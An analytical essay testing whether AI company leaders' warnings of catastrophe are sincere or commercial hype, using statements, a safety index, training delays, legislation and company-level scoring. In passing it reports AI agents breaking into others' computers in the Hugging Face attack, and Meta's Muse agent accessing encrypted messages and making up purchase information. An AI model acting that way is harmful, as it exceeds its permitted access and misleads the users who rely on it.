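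Mustafa Suleyman's public statements about AI's dangers have changed over time. At a London conference in 2015, while at DeepMind, he described AI as a tool that people would control and direct, like a washing machine or a tractor. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection, a stand-alone lab. In 2023 he published *The Coming Wave*, which warned of engineered pandemics, among other dangers, but told *MIT Technology Review* that talk of existential risk was a "completely bonkers distraction". He joined Microsoft in 2024. By September 2026 he was calling the Hugging Face attack a warning shot and introducing Microsoft's draft code of conduct. Duprey reports that the code requires Microsoft's models to communicate in ways that people can understand.

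The business model explanation predicts that Suleyman would sound most alarmed at Inflection and calmer at Google and Microsoft. This prediction holds reasonably well for misuse, since his book came out while he ran Inflection. It fails for loss of control, because he came closest to a warning at Microsoft, the largest of his employers. His alarm about losing control mostly grew over time. Nadella, who stayed at Microsoft throughout, moved in the same direction between 2023 and 2026, so Suleyman's change of job explains little of his shift.

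His view of AI as a tool under human direction has hardly changed since 2015. In 2026 he told Reuters that "people matter more than AI," and Microsoft's draft rejected the idea that models deserve rights. But he seems to have changed his mind about how hard it will be to keep the tool under control.

Geoffrey Hinton's case is especially useful because his statements before and after leaving Google are only weeks apart. Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, worked for Google for ten years. In March 2023, a CBS interviewer asked him about the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He said it was "not inconceivable" and that this was all he would say. He resigned at the start of May, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google. By the end of that month he had signed the extinction statement, and in December 2024 he put the chance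 of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%.

AI did not change much between March and May 2023, but Hinton left Google in that time, and it looks as though working there had kept him quieter than his beliefs warranted. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away. He changed his mind while still at Google, but fully expressed his new belief only after leaving. This supports the form of the business model explanation in which a diversified company discourages people from saying what they fear. It counts against the hype hypothesis, because Hinton became one of the best-known people to warn of extinction when he no longer had an AI employer to promote.

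Hassabis, however, signed the same statement while running Google's AI lab, so Google evidently did not stop everyone from warning. Hinton may have felt a constraint that nobody had imposed on him, or the constraint may have been real and Hassabis had enough standing to ignore it.

LeCun made a bigger change when he left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, but as Alexander noted, he still says he isn't worried. He no longer has Meta's advertising business to protect, though he has a new commercial reason to dismiss the risk. His company is developing an alternative to large language models, which he argues will never reach human-level intelligence on their own. Telling investors that his competitors' models could soon become dangerously powerful would weaken his case for the company. His consistency is therefore only mild evidence that he believes what he says. It would be much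 stronger evidence if he had gone back to being only a professor.

Musk's interests have changed most often. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports that he left OpenAI in February 2018, citing a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was developing its own AI, and founded xAI in 2023. In March 2018, he told an audience in Texas that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He had been saying this before OpenAI existed and continued to say it after founding xAI. In the five years between leaving OpenAI and founding xAI, he still had a motive to warn about AI, because a warning could have hurt OpenAI, which he had come to resent. He also had a motive earlier. In 2016 emails quoted by Tom's Hardware, he feared that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", which is both a fear about AI and a complaint about a rival. But he kept giving the same warning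 as his motives changed, which makes it more likely that he believed it.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the people who stayed in their jobs went from working for a small independent lab to working for an advertising company. Legg warned of catastrophe before the sale and again nine years after it.

### Altman's changes of tone

Altman kept the same job from 2019 onward and changed his message more than any of the other founders. In 2015 he said superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and that July Hagy (2023) still wrote in Fortune that Altman and Musk agreed AI might wipe out humanity. By November, as Lovely reports, Altman was saying he didn't expect humanity to die out and that people were heading towards "the best world ever". His September 2024 essay didn't mention extinction.

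Altman then became worried again. In a podcast interview on 23 August 2026, which Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) summarises in Chinese, he said his two main fears were that people would lose control of very capable AI and that efforts to prevent this would concentrate power in too few hands. At the time, he proposed to keep releasing models and learn from the accidents. On 11 September he told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he had to pause or stop development. Two days later he posted that there were "two ways AI progress could go very badly". *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him describing a "narrow middle path" between losing control of AI and letting one person, company or country use it to dominate everyone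 else.

That post also changes the September count. The danger column was blank for Altman's short reply to Amodei, but this post presents loss of control as a live problem that needs more than ordinary care, so it counts as a catastrophe warning. Of the chief executives whose views that month can be coded, three now count as warning of catastrophe and three do not. Under the invented probabilities used earlier, this moves the September answers from slightly against the broad version of the hype hypothesis to neutral.

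A single fixed belief could explain some of the changes. Suppose Altman has always thought that superhuman AI, if it arrived, would have a 20% chance of escaping human control. If in 2015 he gave it a 1% chance of arriving within five years, he would have put the risk over that period at 0.2%. If by 2026 he gave it an 80% chance of arriving within five years, he would have put the risk at 16%. He would have become more alarmed as AI improved while changing his mind only about when superhuman AI would arrive.

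Altman's earlier beliefs don't easily explain his tone in 2023 and 2024. Superhuman AI seemed much closer after GPT-4 than it had in 2015, so if his beliefs had stayed fixed, he should have sounded graver, but he sounded more cheerful. The explanation works only if his estimate of 20% fell sharply, which it might have. The August interview suggests a reason, since he thought that the experience of ChatGPT's billion users had vindicated learning through release. But Hinton and Bengio, who had no AI company to run, became more worried in 2023 as they watched the same technology. Lovely's explanation, that investors, lawyers and the fear of regulation had begun to influence Altman, fits those two years better than any evidence about AI does.

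Altman's emphasis changed more clearly than his opinion did. Someone who says he doesn't think we will all go extinct may still put the chance at 10%, and Altman was predicting "great companies" even when he predicted the end of the world. But the change in emphasis matters to the hype hypothesis, which is about why people warn, because warning is largely a matter of emphasis.

The timing of his turn in 2026 has more than one possible explanation. He cannot simply have copied Amodei, because he described the danger of losing control three weeks before Amodei's essay and gave the Fortune interview the day before it. The Hugging Face attack in July does not fully account for his support for a slowdown either, because in late August he was still recommending release and correction. After that, but before he supported a slowdown, the Anthropic researcher resigned and there was what Berkowitz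 called a "sudden surge of public and congressional outrage". His support therefore looks like a response to pressure, but OpenAI had already said in August that it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns.

He also told Shontell that a stock market listing would be "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would not happen before 2027. This is what the Chinese commentary on the "five men" would lead us to expect if he needed a respectable reason to delay, but a worried chief executive would do the same.

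His statements since then have been less uniform than the headlines suggest. In his post of 13 September he accepted that pacing would have a downside, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), but he did not think it would end innovation, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. In October he told Politico that the world should accept some harm from AI in return for its benefits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, notes that Altman still differed from Anthropic on regulation. Altman excluded catastrophic risks and loss of control from the harms worth accepting, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*. A coder who saw only Stanciuc's headline might miss this and take the remark for another swing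 toward reassurance.

On 30 November, hours after Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model, Altman went further and asked for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", which could rise as safety measures improved (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). In the same announcement, he called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. This was the second time that autumn he had answered Amodei on the same day, so he may have been motivated partly by competition for a reputation for being careful.

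Another reason not to rely heavily on Altman's warnings or reassurances is that his honesty about safety has been challenged under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. The jury later rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so the verdict isn't evidence of whether Altman means his warnings. If Murati is right, his statements about safety are weaker evidence of what he believes than the same statements from someone else would be.

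A single code for Altman would depend on the year chosen, since he warns in 2015, 2023 and 2026 but is silent in his 2024 essay. It is better to code him separately for each period and accept that his earlier beliefs explain his warnings in 2015 and 2026 fairly well but his optimism in between rather badly.

### How worried people end up at the same companies

In a May 2015 email to Musk, Altman gave the reasoning that led to OpenAI, which was that AI was dangerous and nobody could stop it, so somebody better than Google should build it first. People who accept this argument have a reason to start an AI lab that people who think AI is harmless don't have. Anthropic's founders reasoned similarly in 2021, when they left OpenAI to start a lab that would put safety first. Engineers who shared their worries then recommended the company to one another.

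Self-selection, in which people's beliefs decide which companies they found or join, can produce a strong link between business and warnings even if no company influences what anyone says. In an imaginary industry, 1,000 people are able to found an AI company, and 100 of them fear catastrophe. One in five of those 100 starts a safety-minded lab, as does one in a hundred of the other 900. That gives 20 fearful founders and nine others, so 69% of the people running such labs fear catastrophe, compared with about 8% of everyone else. A critic who surveyed them would find that heads of safety-minded labs warn far more often than other executives, and might conclude that the labs profit from fear, even though the founders were afraid before they started the labs.

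Selection probably also affects who leads the companies that dismiss warnings of catastrophe. Boards of retailers and chipmakers choose chief executives for their ability to run the business, and someone preoccupied with extinction is unlikely to want the job or get it.

The business still matters. Once a worried founder has built a lab with a reputation for safety, each new warning both expresses an old belief and supports the brand. If the hype hypothesis is right, the founder would mostly stop warning if that benefit disappeared. But Anthropic has had the benefit since it was founded, so there is no record of how it would behave without it. Regressing warnings on business model while controlling for earlier beliefs would not help much either, because those beliefs are part of the reason the business exists.

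Self-interest may also enter when founders go from believing that AI is dangerous to deciding that they should build it. Many people have thought AI dangerous without concluding that they personally should build it. When OpenAI launched with a promise of openness, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared the idea to sending every household instructions for making a nuclear weapon so that no country could monopolise them. Altman's answer, which he had given Musk privately in June, was that spreading AI among individuals "seems the safest". Perhaps he was right, but the decision to build AI brought in the money, and an old blog post about the danger does not show that this decision was disinterested. Selection also favours people who make that decision, as those who come to fear AI and stop believing that they should build it tend to leave. Jacob Coxon, for example, left Anthropic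 in September 2026.

A change of chief executive could help show whether a company's warnings come from its founder's beliefs or its commercial interests, because the new leader inherits those interests without having chosen them out of fear. Amazon passed from Bezos to Jassy in 2021, but we can learn little from that change because neither man warned of catastrophe. No stand-alone lab compared here has yet passed from a founder who warned to a lasting successor from outside.

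## Checking words against costly actions

Until a lab changes hands, a tester can compare what companies say with what they give up. An executive can predict extinction in an interview without losing customers. If the warnings express real fear, the companies that warn should also take more actions that lose them money, time or freedom. If the warnings are marketing, those companies should stop acting on them once the losses get large.

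Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of companies whose leaders fear catastrophe would give up a billion dollars for safety, and 5% of companies whose leaders pretend to fear it would. Sincere companies would then be six times as likely as the others to make the sacrifice, so making it would be evidence that the fear is real. Not making it would be only weak evidence of pretence, because 70% of sincere companies wouldn't make it either, compared with 95% of the others.

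Unlike costly actions, cheap precautions are stronger evidence when a company lacks them than when it has them. Suppose 90% of leaders who fear catastrophe would hire a safety team, as would 50% of those who only pretend to fear it. Having a team is then weak evidence of real fear, favoring it by 1.8 to 1, while lacking one favors pretense by 5 to 1.

The action must also have a net cost, because a precaution that attracts customers or investors can pay for itself, especially at a company like Anthropic that markets itself on safety.

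### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of what companies do about the danger. Its summer edition compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew, on the American scale from F (0) to A (4.0). They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked, and each company's overall score is the average of its domain scores.

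| Company | Overall score | Existential safety | What its leader said, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | Warns |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | Warns |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | Hassabis warns; Pichai calls the risk manageable |
| Meta | 1.32 | F | Calls the risk manageable |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Warns |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Doesn't warn |

The other three companies are Chinese: Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87) and DeepSeek (0.47). Nobody has coded their leaders' statements yet, so the comparison can't include them. The index leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

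The most relevant domain is existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling systems as capable as people, watches for misbehaviour when its own staff use its models, and does or supports research on the problem. No company got more than a D+ in this domain.

If Pichai speaks for Google, the three companies whose chief executives warn have an average overall score of 1.86, and the other three average 1.22. This seems to be only weak evidence that the warnings are sincere, because five of the 20 possible groups of three companies average at least 1.86, so a gap this large would occur by chance a quarter of the time. xAI's low score narrows the gap. Without xAI, the companies that warn would average 2.47.

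### Points for warning

One of the 37 indicators measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and raise them with outsiders. Another records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Companies therefore earn credit for warning, so their scores are not a fully independent check on their warnings.

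Both indicators belong to the information-sharing domain, so a tester can drop that domain and average the other five. The averages are rough because the institute published only letter grades for each domain. They are about 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta, 0.3 for xAI and 0 for Mistral. The companies rank in the same order as they do with the domain included, so the circular indicators did not produce the ranking.

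The graders could still have favoured companies that share their worries, because they knew which company they were grading. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, campaigns on this risk. One of the seven graders, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 extinction statement. Another, Sneha Revanur, founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. But favouritism wasn't evident in the domain the graders presumably care about most, where Altman's and Amodei's companies got a D+ and Musk's failed.

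A bigger problem for this test is that the index measures visible care more than cost. Much of it covers paperwork, and publishing a safety document costs a large company very little. Spending on protecting its weights from thieves could be a real sacrifice, but the institute couldn't grade that because companies rarely disclose it.

### xAI's failing grade

Musk warns of catastrophe, yet his company, xAI, failed the reviewers' assessment. They found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. xAI has published a safety framework (a document setting out which dangerous abilities would call for which safeguards), but the reviewers found nothing in it that connects a worrying test result to the decision to release a model. The company fell from fourth place to seventh in six months. It also didn't return the institute's survey, which it had always done before, so it may be doing some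 safety work that it keeps secret.

A safety team costs little, and nearly any owner who feared catastrophe would pay for one, so its absence at xAI is fairly strong evidence that such fear doesn't determine how Musk runs the company. It is much weaker evidence that his warnings are marketing. Someone who warned in order to sell xAI as the responsible choice would also have wanted the safety team and the paperwork, which customers and reporters can check. Musk was also giving the same warning years before xAI existed.

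Musk may believe the warning but fail to act on it, as people often do with their beliefs, or he may think the measures in the index wouldn't help. Either way, his warning would be sincere, so a low score doesn't prove that a lab's leader is lying.

### Three delays

Delays are easier to interpret than grades because they clearly set a company back. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that the company also moved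 more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to alignment and related work.

The delay won't do much for safety by itself. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed.

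Amodei also made a promise that may matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland predicts that keeping this promise throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and got a 37-day delay to superintelligence. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the promise to a driver's offer to slow down from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

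These estimates are of how much the delay improves safety, but the test depends on how much it cost Anthropic, and an expensive step can still do little good. Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If the next model would have raised that by 10% (an invented figure), a six-week delay would cost about $800 million in revenue. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

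Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading can have many causes, but if shareholders did like the delay, its net cost was smaller than it looks. The niche version of the hype hypothesis predicts that kind of reward. The announcement can't have helped sell shares in the listing, which had raised $81 billion eleven days earlier.

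Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's statement that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training too. A company whose agents have just broken into somebody else's computers has reasons to pause even if its leaders have never worried about extinction, so this pause is weaker evidence that OpenAI's leaders fear extinction than a pause without such an incident would be. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

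Meta's delay of its Muse agent shows why anyone testing the hype hypothesis should record which danger a company was trying to reduce. Zuckerberg held Muse back for what Kanchwala describes as additional checks (*'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*). It came out in September, and by November, according to Paul's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), Meta employees were reporting internally that it had got into users' encrypted messages, made up information about purchases and sent people chats that seemed meant for somebody else.

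The checks may have been genuine despite those failures, but such failures drive customers away. Any sensible company would delay a consumer product to prevent them, whether or not its chief executive worried about extinction. Anthropic's delay was meant to prevent theft of its weights and to make a more powerful model do what its makers intend, which are more directly related to preventing catastrophe.

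### Weaker promises to pause

A promise can be better evidence than a delay, because the company commits itself before it knows what it will have to give up to keep the promise. Several companies used to promise in their safety frameworks that they would pause if a model became too dangerous for their existing safeguards, whatever their competitors did.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these pledges by June 2026. Anthropic had pledged to pause even if its competitors did not, but now pledges only to consider pausing, depending on what they are doing. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to rivals, and Google DeepMind's pledge is effectively void. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the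 panel, complained that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

This looks bad for the companies that warn, because they withdrew the promise when keeping it was becoming likely to hurt them. But Meta, whose chief executive doesn't warn, did the same. All four companies compete with one another, and on this measure a leader's words are almost no help in predicting what the company will do.

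Anthropic later did more than its revised policy required when it slowed down alone in November, without any condition about competitors. But it chose when to slow down and for how long, and a promise is supposed to remove that choice.

### Insincere, or unwilling to stop alone

The simplest explanation for a gap between words and actions is that the speaker doesn't mean the words. In June, Anthropic proposed a worldwide mechanism for slowing AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down. He thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. The AI Daily Brief's *The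 AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists objections to the request, including that it was virtue signalling, that it served regulatory capture, and that it was odd to ask the government to stop work the labs could stop themselves.

The employees answered the last objection in their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which explains that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better by defecting.

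To use invented numbers, a lab's leader might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if every company races, 19% if only this lab stops, and 10% if they all slow down. Stopping alone would wreck the company and lower the risk by one percentage point. This leader could be entirely sincere in urging a joint slowdown while continuing to train models.

Zuckerberg's refusal to join a joint slowdown makes the excuse more plausible. Forlini points out that one large company could undo the slowdown by staying out.

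However, this excuse justifies less than the companies might like. Amodei says Anthropic influences its rivals by example, for instance by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice won them over. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that he also accepts that a company can set an example from second place. That would justify staying near the front of the race, but the company could still move a little more slowly than everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

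Amodei has also written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He didn't say what evidence would persuade him, so outsiders can't tell whether the company is keeping to this.

The two readings imply different attitudes to laws. A sincere company that fears being undercut should welcome a rule that also binds its rivals, even a burdensome one, while an insincere company should support such rules most readily when they are hypothetical. Amodei wants every frontier company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research, while Anthropic by itself will wait 14. A sincere but competitive company would behave this way, but asking for a law that nobody has passed commits a company to nothing, so its response to real bills is a better test.

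### Two California bills

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was the most demanding bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or comparable harm.

Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI also opposed it, a year after Altman had signed the extinction statement. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked for amendments that softened the bill, and got many of them. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it. Musk posted that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill.

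SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires much less. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted similar federal or European rules, and TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill.

If big AI companies warned of catastrophe to achieve regulatory capture, they would have had reason to support SB 1047, but three of the biggest tried to stop it. That counts heavily against Andreessen's version of the claim. It counts less against Sacks's accusation, which is only about Anthropic. Supporting SB 53 also required little of Anthropic, since it was already publishing most of what the law requires, and making rivals do the same takes away one of their advantages.

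Musk's support for SB 1047 is harder to explain by self-interest, because the bill would have covered xAI, which had a less developed safety programme than the other labs. However, he was suing OpenAI, which opposed the bill, so he may have enjoyed taking the other side. He also didn't keep supporting regulation, and in May 2026 he was among the executives who lobbied Trump against a compulsory safety review.

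OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is the clearest gap between words and actions in this record, because fear of being undercut by competitors can't explain it. The bill would have bound Google, Meta and Anthropic too. A company can sincerely prefer one national law to fifty state ones, as Kwon argued, but Congress wasn't close to passing a national law, so the practical alternative to the bill was no binding rule.

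## Scoring the explanations on one set of companies

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is awkward for the company, but one company's behavior isn't enough to test a hypothesis about a whole industry. That requires scoring every explanation on the same companies. The table uses the nine companies from the earlier tests and adds Cohere.

| Company | What its chief executive says | Business | Best model's weights | Earlier beliefs |
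|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warns | Stand-alone lab | Closed | Worried |
| OpenAI | Warns | Stand-alone lab | Closed | Worried |
| xAI | Warns | Stand-alone lab | Open | Worried |
| Google | Manageable | Diversified | Closed | No clear record |
| Microsoft | Manageable | Diversified | Closed | No record found |
| Meta | Manageable | Diversified | Open | Unworried |
| Amazon | Silent | Diversified | Closed | Unworried (Bezos) |
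| Nvidia | Dismisses | Chipmaker | Open | No record found |
| Mistral | Doesn't warn | Stand-alone lab | Closed | No record found |
| Cohere | Manageable | Stand-alone lab | Closed | No record found |

The statements date from 2023 to 2025, and the weights column gives each company's policy at the time its leader made the deciding statement. The last column covers what founders or chief executives said before 2020.

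There is better evidence for Amodei's entry in that column than his 2016 paper on accidents. Alexander links to a 62-page strategy debate from October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology. The participants included Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Taking part doesn't prove that Amodei shared this fear, but by 2017 he was working mainly on safety at OpenAI and worrying publicly about an arms race between AI developers.

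Statements from late 2026 fill two gaps in the September record but don't change who warns of catastrophe. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) reports that an Amazon spokesperson said companies should release models when they are ready and safe, but did not ask for a slowdown. In October Jassy said on a podcast that cybersecurity was a more urgent concern than exotic scenarios in which AI destroys humanity, according to 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview. That changes his classification from silent to roughly "manageable".

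Mistral's Arthur Mensch told CNBC on 29 September that the American safety debate "has been a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Constantin (2026) reports in *'A cover for the negligence'* that Mensch also said agents can do unexpected things and that companies need systems to contain them. He was describing a problem that good engineering can handle, so he still isn't warning of catastrophe.

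### Scores and misfits

An explanation scores a point for each company where it correctly predicts whether the chief executive warns of catastrophe. The niche version appears twice because its score depends on which feature its defender names.

| Explanation | Correct | Misfits |
|---|---|---|
| Broad version | 3 of 10 | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Mistral, Cohere |
| Niche version, safety brand | 8 of 10 | OpenAI, xAI |
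| Business model, or niche version with AI models as the only major product | 8 of 10 | Mistral, Cohere |
| Open weights | 4 of 10 | xAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere |
| Earlier beliefs | 5 of 5 | None, but it makes no prediction for five companies |

The business model explanation gets eight of the ten companies right, only one more than predicting that no chief executive would warn. The score also depends on which companies are included. Replacing Cohere with Apple, whose chief executive is silent, would raise it to nine.

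No company contradicts the earlier-beliefs explanation, but it also had the easiest test. Reporters dig up old quotations from people famous for their views on AI risk, and nobody seems to have searched as hard for what Nadella or Mensch once thought. An old warning from either would make his company the first to contradict the explanation. The point it gets for Amazon is also doubtful, because Bezos held the early belief and Jassy now runs the company.

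### Changing three doubtful codings

Google, Microsoft and xAI are the hardest companies to classify. Someone classifying the companies would count Google as warning of catastrophe if they gave more weight to Pichai's statement that the underlying risk is high. They would count Microsoft too if they took Kevin Scott's signature on the extinction statement as the company's position. xAI now belongs to SpaceX and keeps its best model closed, so they could classify both its business and its release policy differently.

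| Explanation | As coded | Google warns | Microsoft warns | xAI diversified and closed | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad version | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Niche version, safety brand | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Business model | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Open weights | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Earlier beliefs (out of 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Nobody warns | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

With all three changes, the business model explanation does no better than predicting that nobody warns, and the open-weights explanation scores higher. If the tester also used 2025 release policies for Mistral and Cohere, which were both publishing the weights of their best models by the end of that year, the open-weights explanation would score nine out of ten. None of these codings is absurd, so a tester who preferred either explanation could make it win without misquoting anybody.

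The explanation based on earlier beliefs holds up better, though its score can change too. If Hassabis speaks for Google, the early warnings from his co-founder Shane Legg count as a sixth success for it. Suleyman compared AI to a washing machine in 2015, so if he speaks for Microsoft and his "warning shot" remark counts as a warning, Microsoft becomes the first company that doesn't fit.

### How little ten companies can prove

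If Google counts as warning, four of the ten companies warn. There are 210 ways to choose four companies out of ten, so a feature assigned to four companies at random would have a 1 in 210 chance, or about 0.005, of matching exactly the four that warn. Researchers often treat probabilities below 0.05 as statistically significant, so a perfect match would look like strong evidence.

With one misfit in each direction, the feature belongs to three of the four companies that warn and one of the six that don't. This can happen in 4 × 6 = 24 ways, and the perfect match makes 25. A random assignment would therefore fit at least this well in 25 of 210 cases, a probability of about 0.12.

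With the original codings, only three companies warn. If a missing record counts as no early worry, exactly those three worried early, a match with a 1 in 120 probability of occurring by chance. The business model result is weaker. Five companies are stand-alone labs, including all three that warn, but five companies chosen at random would include those three with a probability of 1 in 12.

These figures apply only to a feature that the tester named in advance. Someone who tried 20 unrelated features, each belonging to four companies, would have about a 9% chance of finding at least one that perfectly matched the four companies that warn. The chance would rise to about 92% if a match could include at most one company that has the feature but doesn't warn and at most one that warns but lacks the feature. Twenty features would be easy to find, because companies differ in their headquarters,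 age, number of employees, founders' degrees and many other ways.

Adding more companies doesn't necessarily help. If a tester added ten banks, none of which warned, the chance of matching the original three that warned by luck would fall to one in 1,140, but the tester would have learned nothing about why AI companies warn. The 13 developers of general-purpose AI that Saeri and colleagues found among the 100 largest listed companies are a more sensible larger sample, but only two acknowledged misalignment. None of the 100 acknowledged the danger of developers racing at the expense of safety, so there are no differences between them to explain on that point.

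The number of companies that warn may not need a special explanation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Ten people drawn at random from those respondents would include about four who were this worried. Three or four warning companies out of ten is therefore not obviously more than we would expect, although chief executives aren't a random sample of researchers and answering a survey is different from warning the public.

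### Shared lineage

All these calculations treat companies as separate cases, but the companies are connected through their founders and leaders. Musk co-founded OpenAI before starting a competitor (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk is a ‘jerk’ but was a ‘talent magnet’ for OpenAI*). Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, and Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis before he went to Microsoft (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

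Microsoft also funded OpenAI. *A Musk-Altman spat about Microsoft*, from coverage of their court case, quotes a text in which Altman told Musk that OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars". Altman thought Microsoft was the best way to get the money.

Some of the ideas came from the same person, Eliezer Yudkowsky. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, an investor. Thiel's conversations with Altman about DeepMind's progress then contributed to the creation of OpenAI. In a February 2023 post reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky also took part in the 2013 debate with Amodei.

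Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI share a lineage, so their warnings are closer to one case than three. This weakens the earlier-beliefs explanation as well as the business model one, because these are also the three companies whose leaders have a record of early worry. The table can't show whether each founder became worried independently or picked up the worry, and the habit of talking about it, from the same small circle.

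Lineage also changes the earlier likelihood calculation, which treated nine companies as independent and came out about 13 to 1 against the broad version. A harsh correction would reduce them to three cases. The three related labs are one, the five big American companies are another because they invest in the same labs and do so much business with one another, and Mistral is the third. Only the related labs warn. With the same invented probabilities, the ratio is:

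(7/3) × (3/7)² = 3/7

The result is now only about 2.3 times as probable if the broad version is false.

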